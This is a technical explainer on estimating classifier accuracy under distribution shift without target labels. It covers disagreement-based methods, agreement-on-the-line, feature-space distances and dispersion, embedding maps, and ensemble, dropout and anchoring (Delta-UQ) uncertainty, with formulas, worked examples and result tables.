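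Later tests were less favourable to GDE, which estimated accuracy well on images altered by effects such as blur and noise but poorly when the style of the images changed. *Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation of Deep Visual Models using Domain-Adaptive Adversarial Perturbation* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2023) tested GDE on 63 shifts, using five pairs of networks for each estimate. The MAE was 2.99 points on corrupted CIFAR-10 images but 37.52 on Office-Home, which contains 65 kinds of object in four styles. For networks trained on ordinary photographs and tested on clip art, it was 50.49 points.

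### Agreement-on-the-line

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for estimating target accuracy that does not require disagreement to equal error. It builds on a finding by Miller and colleagues that the target accuracies of many models, plotted against their source accuracies, often lie close to a straight line. This line would give any new model's target accuracy from its source accuracy, but fitting it requires target labels. Baek and colleagues found that the agreement rates of pairs of neural networks, plotted the same way, often lie on nearly the same line, and measuring agreement requires no labels.

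The owner would first train several networks and measure how often each pair agrees on the held-out photographs and on the sketches. The next step is to transform these rates with $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which makes the relationship straighter. A regression over all pairs then gives a slope $a$ and an intercept $b$:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{agreement}_T) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{agreement}_S) + b.$$

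If the points lie close to the line, the owner reuses $a$ and $b$ for accuracy:

$$\hat a_T = \Phi\bigl(a\,\Phi^{-1}(a_S) + b\bigr).$$

Suppose one pair agrees on 93% of the photographs and 77% of the sketches, and another on 84% and 62%. After $\Phi^{-1}$ is applied to these rates, the line through the two points has a slope of 0.90 and an intercept of −0.59. For a network with 95% accuracy on the photographs, $\Phi^{-1}(0.95)$ is 1.645, and the line maps this to 0.89. Since $\Phi(0.89)$ is about 0.81, the predicted accuracy on the sketches is about 81%. In practice the fit would use many more pairs.

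This version, ALine-S, uses a network's agreement with the others only to fit the line. A second version, ALine-D, also uses how far each pair lies from the line. For each pair it sets up the equation

$$\tfrac12\bigl(z_T(h) + z_T(h')\bigr) = \Phi^{-1}(\text{agreement}_T) + a\Bigl[\tfrac12\bigl(z_S(h) + z_S(h')\bigr) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{agreement}_S)\Bigr],$$

where $z_S$ and $z_T$ are the transformed source and target accuracies. Only the two $z_T$ on the left are unknown. Two models give one equation with two unknowns, so the method needs at least three models, which give three equations. With more models there are more equations than unknowns, and a least-squares fit combines them.

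Baek and colleagues used 50 networks for ImageNetV2, a re-collected version of ImageNet, and at least 150 for each of the other shifts. The table shows how well a line fitted the agreement rates (1 is a perfect fit). It also shows the MAE of three estimators, in percentage points. "Direct agreement" uses the agreement rate as the predicted accuracy.

| Shift | $R^2$ of agreement line | ALine-D | ATC | Direct agreement |
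|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (re-collected images) | 0.997 | 1.11 | 1.21 | 5.98 |
| CIFAR-10.2 (re-collected images) | 0.996 | 3.93 | 4.35 | 5.42 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.993 | 2.06 | 1.14 | 6.70 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.996 | 1.45 | 1.78 | 3.47 |
| fMoW (satellite images) | 0.995 | 1.30 | 1.53 | 8.99 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue images) | 0.226 | 5.47 | 11.93 | 6.79 |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras) | 0.424 | 4.95 | 12.12 | 7.35 |

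When the line fits well, ALine-D is only slightly better than ATC on most shifts and worse on ImageNetV2. Baek and colleagues found that ATC's estimates were poor mainly for weak models, while ALine-D's were about equally accurate for weak and strong ones. On Camelyon17 and iWildCam, neither accuracy nor agreement follows a clear line. ALine-D is still better than ATC on both, but average confidence, with an error of 4.46 points, is slightly better than ALine-D on iWildCam.

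A poor fit is a useful warning because the owner can see it without labels, but a good fit is weaker evidence because agreement can follow a straight line with the wrong slope. On foggy CIFAR-10 images, for instance, random forests, nearest-neighbour classifiers and other older kinds of model lay on the same accuracy line as the neural networks, but their agreement lines did not match it.

Baek and colleagues also used copies of a single network, saved as it trained, as the set of models, so the method does not always require many separate training runs. The MAE was 2.19 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.61 on ImageNetV2, somewhat worse than with independently trained networks.

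### Pre-trained foundation models

Foundation models are large networks trained on broad collections of data and then adapted to a particular task. The owner might take CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, and train only a new final layer on the photographs. Models from repeated runs would share nearly all their weights, so they might also share most of their mistakes on the sketches.

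*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested three ways to make such runs differ: random initial weights in the final layer, a different order of the training examples, and a different random tenth of the training data. With CLIP, all three gave straight agreement lines, but only random initial weights gave one that matched the accuracy line. The other two lay too close to the diagonal, because the models agreed almost as often on the target as on the source. Runs can therefore pass the label-free check for a straight agreement line even when the accuracy estimates are wrong.

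The paper measures error as a percentage of the true accuracy, so a 10% error at a true accuracy of 50% is five points. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, ALine-D had an average error of 14.6% with random initial weights, 37.0% with different data orders and 35.9% with different data subsets. Random initial weights also gave the lowest errors with the language models GPT2 and OPT, but the three errors were closer together, probably because fine-tuning changed all the weights. For networks trained from scratch, by contrast, Jiang and colleagues found all sources of randomness almost equally effective.

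With suitable runs, the method worked well on changes of style. On the four Office-Home targets, ALine-S had errors of 10% to 14%, while ATC had errors of 28% to 84%. ATC was better on ImageNetV2, with an error of 3.0% against 8.4%. These comparisons exclude shifts where the agreement line had an $R^2$ of 0.95 or less, so they show how the method performs after its own check has removed the most doubtful cases.

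The set can also include language models from different families. Fine-tuned versions of OPT, GPT2, GPT-Neo, Llama 2 and two models derived from Llama 2 lay on one accuracy line, and their agreement line matched it. The largest had about seven billion parameters, and the tasks were text classification and finding answers in a passage. Agreement did not reliably predict accuracy for the pre-trained models without fine-tuning, so these results do not carry over to a model that is only prompted.

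### Models adapted to the target

A second model can also replace the missing labels directly if it is accurate on the target. For any two models,

$$\lvert d_T(h,h') - e_T(h) \rvert \le e_T(h'),$$

where $e_T$ is the error rate on the target. If $h'$ classifies 95% of the sketches correctly, its disagreement rate with the owner's network is within five points of that network's error rate. This holds however many mistakes the two models share.

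*Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations* (Chuang, Torralba and Jegelka, 2020) obtains such models through domain adaptation, which here means training a network on both labelled source data and unlabelled target data. The first part of the network, the encoder, learns representations whose distributions are similar for source and target, and the second part learns to classify the source representations. This is meant to place sketched horses near photographed horses, so that the same classifier works for both.

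Many networks may satisfy these conditions equally well. Chuang and colleagues call them check models and use the one that disagrees most with the classifier under test:

$$\hat e_T(h) = \max_{h' \in \mathcal{P}} d_T(h, h'),$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of check models. This estimate is the proxy risk. To compute it, they train one check model and then continue training it to disagree with $h$ on the target, with a penalty if its source error or the difference between its representations grows. The proxy risk differs from the true error by at most the target error of the worst check model in the set.

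That error is unknown, and matching the two distributions does not guarantee that it is small. An encoder could place sketched horses near photographed dogs and sketched dogs near photographed horses. The distributions would match perfectly, but every sketched horse and dog would be misclassified. Chuang and colleagues found that very flexible encoders make this problem worse, so they limit the encoder's depth. Matching can also cause errors when class frequencies change. In a horse breeder's archive, where horses are more common than in the photographs, the representations can match those of the photographs only if some horses are placed among the other classes.

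In the original experiments, proxy risk had an average error of 7.3 points across 12 shifts between digit datasets and 3.4 points across six shifts between sets of office objects. A confidence baseline with the same formula as DoC had errors of 40.6 and 10.6 points. Lee and colleagues later measured errors of 9.63 and 4.64 points for proxy risk on similar data, but an error of 26.34 points on corrupted CIFAR-100 images. They caution that they may not have found the best settings for the earlier methods.

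SF-DAP needs no source images or labels when estimating accuracy, which helps if the photographs are confidential. It copies the trained network, freezes the copy's final classifier and adapts the earlier layers to the target data. This training favours confident predictions spread evenly over the classes, and it uses the copy's own predictions as temporary labels. The disagreement between the original and the adapted copy gives a first estimate of the error.

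The copy may keep some of the original's mistakes, which would make this estimate too low. Lee and colleagues therefore give the copy a slightly altered version of each input, chosen to change its output as much as possible. An input near the boundary between two classes is likely to switch class and add a disagreement. The size of the alteration depends on the copy's uncertainty, how much its output differs from the original's, the number of classes and the spread of colours in the source and target images. The inequality above does not justify these alterations, since they can also create disagreements where both models were right.

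They nevertheless worked well in the tests. Over the 63 shifts, SF-DAP had an MAE of 3.33 points, compared with 14.00 for GDE and 14.27 for proxy risk. An earlier method by Chen and colleagues, which takes a majority vote among several adapted models, also had an MAE of 3.33. Chen's method did better than SF-DAP on three of the six groups of datasets and worse on the other three. SF-DAP still had large errors on some shifts, such as 11.98 points on the shift from product photographs to clip art.

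### How many models each method needs

The table counts the models required in addition to the one under test.

| Method | Additional models | Use of source data |
|---|---|---|
| GDE | One more training run | Labelled data to train it |
| ALine-D | At least two, possibly saved copies from the same run | Labelled data for training and for measuring source accuracy |
| Proxy risk | One check model trained to disagree | Labelled data to train it |
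| SF-DAP | One adapted copy | None, apart from the colour statistics |

These methods can need more computation than the minimum number of models suggests. Lee and colleagues used five check models for proxy risk, and *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) says the main drawback of the voting method is having to train several auxiliary models. On one shift between sets of office objects, GDE took 27 seconds once its networks were ready, SF-DAP took about six minutes and proxy risk took about 19 minutes. The adapted models must also be retrained for each new target, while the networks for GDE and ALine-D can be reused.

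## Do distance and spread in feature space predict accuracy?

Another group of estimators uses the network's representation of each input, called a feature vector, usually taken from the second-to-last layer. The last layer turns the vector's hundreds or thousands of entries into one score per class. Two images with very different feature vectors can get the same confidence, so a shift may be visible in the vectors but not in the confidence. Using the vectors also takes little extra compute, because the network already produces them and there is no second classifier to train.

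### Turning distance into accuracy

If sketches produce features far from those of photographs, the network is probably less accurate on them. Deng and Zheng based their estimator on this idea. They fitted a regression on the synthetic test sets mentioned earlier to predict accuracy from distance.

They start from a labelled seed set that follows the source distribution but shares no images with the training data. For each new dataset, they cut the objects out of the seed images and paste them onto a patch of an unrelated photograph. They then alter three properties chosen at random from contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness, rotation and position. The objects keep their labels, so the classifier's accuracy on each synthetic dataset is easy to measure.

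The next step is to measure how far each dataset lies from the training data, using the Fréchet distance between their features:

$$\text{FD} = \lVert \mu_S - \mu_T \rVert_2^2 + \text{Tr}\bigl(\Sigma_S + \Sigma_T - 2(\Sigma_S \Sigma_T)^{1/2}\bigr).$$

Here $\mu_S$ and $\mu_T$ are the mean feature vectors, and $\Sigma_S$ and $\Sigma_T$ are the covariance matrices, which describe how the features vary individually and together. Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. With one feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the feature has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on photographs, and a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3 on sketches, the distance is 9 + 4 = 13.

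The simpler of the two regressors is a straight line, $\hat a = w_0 + w_1\,\text{FD}$. The other is a small neural network that takes the distance, the mean feature vector and a condensed version of the covariance matrix as input. The network can learn that some changes in the features don't lower accuracy, while the line depends only on the total distance.

They tested both on a digit classifier trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs into 12 classes. The table compares the predicted and true accuracies, in percent. The last column gives a simple baseline, the share of images that the classifier labels with a confidence above 0.8.

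| Test set | True accuracy | Line | Neural network | Confidence above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (digits) | 25.46 | 26.28 | 27.52 | 7.97 |
| USPS (digits) | 64.08 | 50.14 | 64.11 | 37.22 |
| Pascal (photographs) | 86.13 | 83.87 | 87.76 | 84.32 |
| Caltech (photographs) | 93.40 | 79.77 | 89.39 | 90.78 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 88.83 | 83.19 | 91.82 | 86.50 |

Across the five sets, the mean absolute error is 7.3 points for the line, 2.1 for the neural network and 10.2 for the baseline. The baseline fails on the digits but has the lowest error on the photographs, at 2.3 points against 2.9 for the neural network. With a threshold of 0.9, however, the baseline's error on the photographs rises to 6.9 points.

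Deng and Zheng also altered the three photograph collections in ways not used in the synthetic sets, such as shearing the images or blanking out patches. Across all nine original and altered sets, the average error was 5.6 points for the line and 2.4 for the neural network, although the line was closer on two sets. The line has just two parameters and worked with only about 50 synthetic sets, while the neural network needed far more sets and more images in each.

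Like the fitted version of DoC, the method assumes that the synthetic alterations resemble the real shift. If they don't, the regression still returns an accuracy estimate, with no warning that it is extrapolating.

### From synthetic to natural shifts

Guillory and colleagues tested this assumption on their 12 ImageNet networks. For each network, they fitted a line to predict accuracy loss from distance, using images with noise, weather effects and digital distortions. They then applied the line to images with other corruptions, mostly blurs, and to the six natural test sets.

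Besides the Fréchet distance, they tried the maximum mean discrepancy, which they computed as the distance between the mean feature vectors. They also trained a linear discriminator to tell source features from target features and used two measures of its success as distances. The first was the AUC, which measures how well the discriminator ranks target inputs above source inputs. The second was the A-proxy, $2(1 - 2 \times \text{error})$, which is 0 for a discriminator at chance and 2 for a perfect one. The table gives the MAE in percentage points.

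| Measure | Other corruptions | Natural shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance | 3.8 | 11.3 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 4.9 | 10.4 |
| Discriminator, AUC | 4.2 | 20.7 |
| Discriminator, A-proxy | 5.2 | 33.5 |
| Average confidence, no fitting | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| DoC with a fitted line | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| Assuming no loss of accuracy | 32.8 | 23.4 |

All four distances beat average confidence on new corruptions, and the Fréchet distance was as good as DoC. On natural shifts, all four did worse than average confidence, and the A-proxy did worse than assuming no change in accuracy. (The figure for average confidence is 9.2 points in the paper's main text rather than 8.7, which does not change the order.) Testing only on corrupted images would therefore have made distance look like an excellent predictor.

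Across all networks and natural test sets, the discriminators' scores correlated with the accuracy loss more strongly than the Fréchet distance did. Their predictions were still the worst, because the lines fitted on corruptions did not hold for the natural shifts.

However, lines fitted on natural shifts predicted accuracy on the two groups of corruptions better with the Fréchet distance, which had errors of 5.6 and 4.5 points, than with DoC, which had errors of 7.0 and 9.6. But the owner needs to predict in the opposite direction, from corruptions to a natural shift.

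Distances still failed to predict accuracy well on natural shifts when a neural network replaced the line. This network received only the distance, whereas Deng and Zheng's more accurate regressor also used the mean and covariance of the features. The negative result therefore applies to distance alone and does not settle whether richer descriptions of the features would work on natural shifts.

### Why a long move can be harmless

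The last layer gives class $j$ the score $w_j \cdot z + b_j$, where $z$ is the feature vector and $w_j$ and $b_j$ are learned weights. The network prefers class $i$ to class $j$ when

$$(w_i - w_j)\cdot z + (b_i - b_j) > 0.$$

If a shift adds the vector $\delta$ to every feature vector, the left side changes by $(w_i - w_j)\cdot\delta$. A shift perpendicular to $w_i - w_j$ therefore doesn't change the choice between the two classes, however long $\delta$ is. The Fréchet distance still grows by $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$, whatever the direction of $\delta$.

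Suppose a network has two features and calls an image a horse if the first is positive and a dog otherwise. Photographed horses lie around (1, 0) and photographed dogs around (−1, 0), both in tight clusters and in equal numbers. Three archives of sketches, each half horses and half dogs, could then give these results:

| Archive | Horses | Dogs | Fréchet distance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
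| A | (1, 5) | (−1, 5) | 25 | 100% |
| B | (−0.5, 0) | (−2.5, 0) | 2.25 | 50% |
| C | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0% |

The features of archive A have moved a long way without crossing the boundary, while the features of the horses in archive B have moved only a short way but have all crossed it. Archive C is the worst case because the horses and dogs have swapped places. Without labels, its features look exactly like those of the photographs, so no measure of the distance between the two sets could reveal the errors.

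The Caltech photographs in Deng and Zheng's experiment resemble archive A. They show large objects against plain backgrounds, which makes them easy to classify but very unlike the cluttered scenes in the training data. Because the distance was large, the line predicted an accuracy almost 14 points too low. The neural network's prediction was only four points too low, perhaps because some synthetic sets also had plain backgrounds and high accuracy.

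A change in class frequencies can also increase the distance. If an archive contains mostly horses, its mean feature vector moves towards those of horses even if each sketch looks like a photograph. Guillory and colleagues avoided part of this problem by comparing each target set only with source images of the same classes, but the class proportions of an unlabelled archive are unknown.

### Spread between the predicted classes

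Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*, also argue that a large distance from the source need not mean low accuracy. Their alternative, the dispersion score, ignores the source features and measures how far apart the classes lie within the target data. The true classes are unknown, so they group the target inputs by predicted class:

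$$S = \log\left(\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k} m_j\,\lVert \bar z_j - \bar z \rVert_2^2\right),$$

where $k$ is the number of classes, $m_j$ is the number of inputs that the network assigns to class $j$, $\bar z_j$ is their mean feature vector, and $\bar z$ is the mean over all target inputs.

Suppose the network labels 50 of 100 sketches as horses and 50 as dogs, and there is only one feature. If the two groups have means of 1 and −1, the sum is 100 and the score is 4.6. If the means move to 0.4 and −0.4, the sum falls to 16 and the score to 2.8. Moving all the sketches by the same amount does not change the score as long as the predictions stay the same, so the harmless move in archive A no longer counts against the network.

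Good features are usually expected to place different classes far apart and members of the same class close together. Xie and colleagues found that the spread between classes correlated strongly with accuracy under distribution shift, but that compactness within classes did not. This is probably due in part to grouping the inputs by predicted class, because the data is unlabelled. A horse misclassified as a giraffe has features near those of giraffes, so the mistake barely loosens the giraffe cluster. Compactness can also rise or fall as images get worse. Noise may scatter the features of a class, while heavy blur may remove the details that distinguish its members and draw them together. By contrast, when class centres move closer together, more inputs tend to fall near a boundary between classes.

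Like confidence, the dispersion score stays high when wrong predictions form neat, well-separated groups. It is exactly as high on archive C, where the network gets everything wrong, as on the photographs. Converting the score to an accuracy percentage requires a fitted regression, as it does for a distance. Because the formula multiplies by the number of inputs, scores are only comparable between datasets of equal size.

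### Mapping regions of feature space

A single distance or spread summarises the whole target set. *Mapping DNN Embedding Manifolds for Network Generalization Prediction* (O'Brien, Bukowski and colleagues, 2022) instead divides the feature space into regions and records how well the classifier does in each. An embedding is a feature vector, and the manifold is the part of the space that the data occupy.

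They fit a decision tree to the features of labelled source images that the network did not train on. At each step, the tree splits the images by the value of one feature, choosing the split that best separates different outcomes, such as correct detections and misses. After at most ten splits, each image ends up in one of the tree's final regions. If the source accuracy in region $l$ is $a_l$, and $M_l$ of the $M$ target images fall there, the predicted share of correct classifications is

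$$\sum_{l} \frac{M_l}{M}\,a_l.$$

Some target images lie outside the range of values that the source images cover in their region. The method counts these as "unknown" and leaves them out of the sum. For example, if 40 of 100 sketches fall in a region with 95% accuracy, 30 in a region with 70%, and 30 outside the tested ranges, the method predicts 38 + 21 = 59 correct answers, 11 errors and 30 unknowns. The predicted accuracy is then between 59% and 89%. Such a wide interval is of little use for planning, but it does show the owner that the photographs provide no evidence about accuracy on almost a third of the archive.

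O'Brien and colleagues tested the method on three two-class problems: pedestrian or background, melanoma or harmless skin lesion, and animal or object. They used three networks and one or two external datasets for each problem. In one pedestrian test, the method predicted 10% errors and 11% unknowns, and the true error rate was 12%. The true error rate was between the predicted error rate and the total of predicted errors and unknowns in every test except those of one network on the animal problem, where the predictions were slightly too low.

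An earlier method by some of the same researchers needed information such as the weather or the patient's age, as well as the class frequencies. The tree had a better F1 score, which compares predicted and true rates of success and failure, in seven of the nine tests where both could run. The paper does not report an MAE, so its results are hard to compare with those of confidence-based estimators. In the version published a year later, O'Brien, Wolfinger and colleagues (2023) report that the map performed best on average among several recent methods.

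The method assumes that accuracy within a region is the same on source and target. This is a weaker assumption than equal accuracy across the whole dataset, but archive C would still violate it. The check for unknown images is also limited. It uses at most ten of a network's 1,664 or 4,096 features, so a sketch could be unusual in all the others and still count as familiar.

### Markers that need no target data

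The shape of the source features may already indicate how well a network will cope elsewhere. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, looked for such signs in the clouds of feature vectors that each class forms. Three quantities describe these clouds: the effective dimension $D$ (roughly, how many directions a cloud extends in), the effective radius $R$ (its spread relative to its centre) and the utility $\Psi$, a number from 0 to 1 that is low when compressing the clouds has done little to separate them. Together they determine

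$$N_{\text{crit}} = \frac{P\,D}{\Psi\,(1 + R^{-2})},$$

where $P$ is the number of classes. $N_{\text{crit}}$ is the smallest number of dimensions to which one can randomly reduce the features and still have at least an even chance of separating the classes with a flat boundary.

A low effective dimension makes the source classes easier to separate, but it was associated with lower accuracy on new classes. Chou and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with many different settings, kept their features fixed, and trained a new final layer on the labelled images of CIFAR-100, which has different classes. In their poster, they report correlations of 0.68 to 0.95 between effective dimension and accuracy on the new classes for five kinds of network. They suggest that networks with low dimension and utility rely on too few features, and that these features are of little use beyond the source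 data.

They then used the markers to choose between an older and a newer set of weights for the same ImageNet network. Over 14 networks and nine new datasets, this method gave the better weights in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%. Choosing the weights with higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time in the full set of 20 networks. The gap is less impressive than it looks, because using the markers meant choosing the older weights for 13 of the 14 networks. According to the paper's results, always choosing the older weights would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons.

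Like the margin statistics described earlier, these markers do not use the target data, so they can rank networks but cannot estimate accuracy on a particular unlabelled dataset. The link also did not hold for corrupted CIFAR-10 images, where the classes stay the same and the network needs no new final layer. Source accuracy was the best predictor there, but it was not reliable.

### Scores for single images

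The Fréchet regression, the embedding map and, once a regression has been fitted to it, the dispersion score all estimate the accuracy of a whole dataset. The map can also flag single images that fall in regions where most source images were misclassified. Flagging them improved on keeping every prediction in four of the six tests where the classifier was wrong at least 15% of the time, but rarely in tests with lower error rates.

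Recent work on vision-language models has concentrated on flagging individual errors. CLIP and similar models classify an image by comparing its feature vector with the vectors of short texts such as "a photo of a horse". Because the image may be close to the wrong text, *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Haghighat and colleagues, 2025) also compares it with other images. The method reduces the image features to 128 dimensions and fits a Gaussian distribution to the labelled training images of each class. This "probabilistic embedding" describes the class by its typical position and spread. An image gets a high uncertainty score if it is unusual for its predicted class, or if the model's ordinary confidence is low.

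The measure of success is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen error gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct prediction. With one version of CLIP, using the Gaussians gave an AUROC of 88.0% on ordinary ImageNet images, against 84.2% for confidence alone. The Gaussians were still fitted to ordinary ImageNet when tested on other sets of images. They raised the AUROC from 81.3% to 86.2% on the re-collected ImageNetV2 and from 81.5% to 82.5% on corrupted images, but lowered it from 76.1% to 68.8% on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen for being hard.

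Even a perfect AUROC would not give the accuracy of a dataset. If one archive of 100 sketches has 10 errors and another has 50, every error could score higher than every correct prediction in both archives, and the owner still would not know where the errors stop. The owner could count the scores above a cutoff chosen on photographs, as ATC does with confidence, but that cutoff may not suit the sketches even if the ranking is good.

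Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Distribution-Aware Uncertainty Tracking in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, try to adapt such scores to the shift. They also model each class as a Gaussian, but keep updating the Gaussians on the unlabelled images the model receives in use. For each image, they measure how improbable its features are under all the Gaussians together and how evenly probability is spread across the classes. A small network combines these two measures with the image's features to give a risk of error between 0 and 1.

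The updates rely on the model's predicted classes, so they could reinforce a consistent mistake. If the model classifies sketched horses as giraffes, the giraffe Gaussian moves towards the horses, and later horses look like typical giraffes. Averaging the risks over an archive would not give its error rate, because Zhou and colleagues train the risk network on graded targets, which are lower for confusions between related classes and above zero for correct but fragile predictions. A risk of 0.3 therefore does not mean that 30% of such predictions are wrong, even on the source data.

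## How does anchoring measure the uncertainty of a representation?

Many networks can fit the same training photographs. They usually classify new photographs the same way, but they may classify a sketch quite differently, because the training data don't determine how to classify one. This uncertainty about the sketch is epistemic, which means it comes from limited training data and shrinks with more of it. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the data themselves. For example, a drawing may be so rough that nobody can tell whether it shows a horse or a dog, and more training examples would not help.

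A single probability of 0.6 could reflect either kind of uncertainty. Telling the two apart requires several outputs for the same input, and large differences between the outputs suggest epistemic uncertainty. Older methods get these outputs from different networks or from random changes inside one network. Anchoring keeps the network fixed and changes how it represents the input.

### Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

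In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed training $M$ networks separately on the same data. The networks start from different random weights and receive the examples in different orders, which in practice makes the networks different enough. Training each network on its own random resample of the data gave worse results, perhaps because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. For classification, the ensemble averages the networks' class probabilities.

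The two kinds of uncertainty are easiest to separate when the networks predict a number. Network $m$ returns a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$, and the variance of the combined prediction is

$$\sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m - \mu_*)^2,$$

where $\mu_*$ is the average of the means. The first term is the noise that the networks expect in the data, which is aleatoric. The second is their disagreement, which serves as the measure of epistemic uncertainty.

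The drawback is the extra computation. With the recommended default of $M = 5$, the owner of the sketches would have to train five networks and run all five on every sketch.

Monte Carlo dropout estimates uncertainty with only one network. Dropout sets randomly chosen units of a network to zero at each training step to prevent overfitting. It is normally switched off after training, but *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) leaves it on and runs each input through the network $T$ times. Different units drop out each time, so the outputs vary. Their mean is the prediction, and their variance measures its uncertainty. The paper shows that dropout training approximates Bayesian inference in a deep Gaussian process, a statistical model that represents a distribution over functions instead of a single function.

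They illustrate the benefit with an input far from the training data. A single function may give it a class probability of 1 only because the function keeps rising beyond the data. Other functions that fit the data equally well may fall there, so averaging over the functions gives a less extreme probability. The $T$ passes can run in parallel, but the method works only on networks trained with dropout.

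### Shifting the data instead of the weights

*Single Model Uncertainty Estimation via Stochastic Data Centering* (Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy et al., 2022) introduces another way to make the members of an ensemble differ. All the networks start from the same weights, but network $k$ trains on the pairs $(x - c_k, y)$, where the anchor $c_k$ is a different, randomly chosen training example for each network. A new input must be shifted by the same $c_k$ before it goes into network $k$.

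They fitted 20 such networks to a curve with 20 training points. The networks disagreed most in the regions without training points, where a measure of epistemic uncertainty should be highest.

It is surprising that they disagree at all, since subtracting a known constant removes no information. A linear model fitted by least squares would make the same predictions for every anchor, because

$$w(x - c) + b = wx + (b - wc),$$

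and a different value of $b$ makes up for the shift. Neural networks can represent the same functions before and after a shift too, so the difference must come from how they learn.

### Why the shift changes what a network learns

Thiagarajan and colleagues explain the effect with the neural tangent kernel, or NTK, introduced by Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. A kernel is a function that scores how similar two inputs are. The NTK compares how the network's output on each input responds to small changes in the weights $\theta_p$:

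$$K(x, x') = \sum_p \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial \theta_p}\,\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial \theta_p}.$$

If this value is large, a training step that corrects the output on $x'$ also changes the output on $x$ a lot. The kernel therefore determines how much each photograph of a horse affects the prediction for a given sketch.

In an ordinary network the NTK changes during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that it stays constant in the limit of infinitely wide layers, and according to *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024), the resulting theory approximates the training of sufficiently wide networks well. After training to the end on squared error, the limiting network predicts

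$$f_\infty(x) = f_0(x) - K_{xX}K_{XX}^{-1}\bigl(f_0(X) - Y\bigr).$$

Here $f_0$ is the network before training, $X$ and $Y$ are the training inputs and their targets, $K_{xX}$ holds the kernel values between $x$ and each training input, and $K_{XX}$ holds those between each pair of training inputs. The formula uses the kernel to compute the correction at $x$ from the initial network's errors on the training data.

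A kernel is shift-invariant if $K(x - c, x' - c) = K(x, x')$ for every $c$. Any kernel that depends only on the difference $x - x'$ has this property. But for a simple two-layer network and inputs of length 1, the NTK depends on the dot product:

$$K(x, x') = \frac{1}{2\pi}\,x\cdot x'\,\bigl(\pi - \arccos(x\cdot x')\bigr).$$

Shifting both inputs changes their dot product to

$$(x - c)\cdot(x' - c) = x\cdot x' - c\cdot(x + x' - c).$$

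For example, the single numbers 2 and 3 have a product of 6. Subtracting 2 from both gives 0 and 1, whose product is 0, although they are still one unit apart. The shift has changed the similarity that the network uses to generalise from one input to another.

Putting the shifted kernel into the formula for $f_\infty$ gives the key result:

$$f_\infty(x - c) \approx \underbrace{f_0(x) - K_{xX}K_{XX}^{-1}\bigl(f_0(X) - Y\bigr)}_{\text{the same for every anchor}} - \underbrace{g(c, x, X, Y)}_{\text{depends on the anchor}}.$$

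An ordinary deep ensemble varies the first part by changing the initial weights, whereas an anchor ensemble keeps those weights fixed and varies $g$. Shifting the data would make no difference in a network with a shift-invariant kernel.

The exact formula also partly explains why the networks agree near the training data. If $x$ is one of the training inputs, $K_{xX}K_{XX}^{-1}$ selects only that example, and the prediction equals its target for every anchor. The predictions can therefore differ only at other inputs. But the derivation does not show that $g$ grows as the data become scarcer; only experiments support that claim. The derivation also assumes infinitely wide layers and inputs that still have length 1 after the shift.

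### Δ-UQ: one network with many anchors

An anchor ensemble costs as much to train as a deep ensemble. Thiagarajan and colleagues replace it with a single network, in a method called Δ-UQ (the Δ stands for the difference $x - c$, and UQ for uncertainty quantification). The network receives the anchor and the difference together:

$$x \;\to\; [c,\; x - c].$$

Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.7. With an anchor pixel of 0.2, the pair is [0.2, 0.5], and with an anchor pixel of 0.9, it is [0.9, −0.2]. The two entries add up to 0.7 in both cases, so each pair describes the same pixel.

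Only the network's first layer has to change, because the input now has twice as many channels. A colour image has three (red, green and blue), so the anchor and the difference together have six.

At each training step, every image $x$ in the batch gets an anchor, usually another image from a shuffled copy of the batch. The network predicts the class from the pair, and the loss compares this prediction with the label of $x$; the anchor's label is not used. Over many steps, each image appears with many anchors but always with the same label, which pushes the network towards making the same prediction for every anchor.

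For ImageNet, Thiagarajan and colleagues also blurred, cropped or recoloured the anchor in one of every ten batches, but left the difference unchanged. The anchor and the difference then no longer add up exactly to the image, which makes the task harder. This improved the uncertainty estimates, but doing it more often made the predictions worse.

To classify a new input, the method draws $K$ anchors from the training data and computes the mean and standard deviation of the outputs:

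$$\mu(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f([c_k, x - c_k]), \qquad \sigma(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(f([c_k, x - c_k]) - \mu(x)\bigr)^2}.$$

In a classifier, $f$ returns one logit per class, which is the class's score before the scores are turned into probabilities. The mean logits give the prediction. Each class also has a standard deviation, and the average of these standard deviations is the uncertainty of the input.

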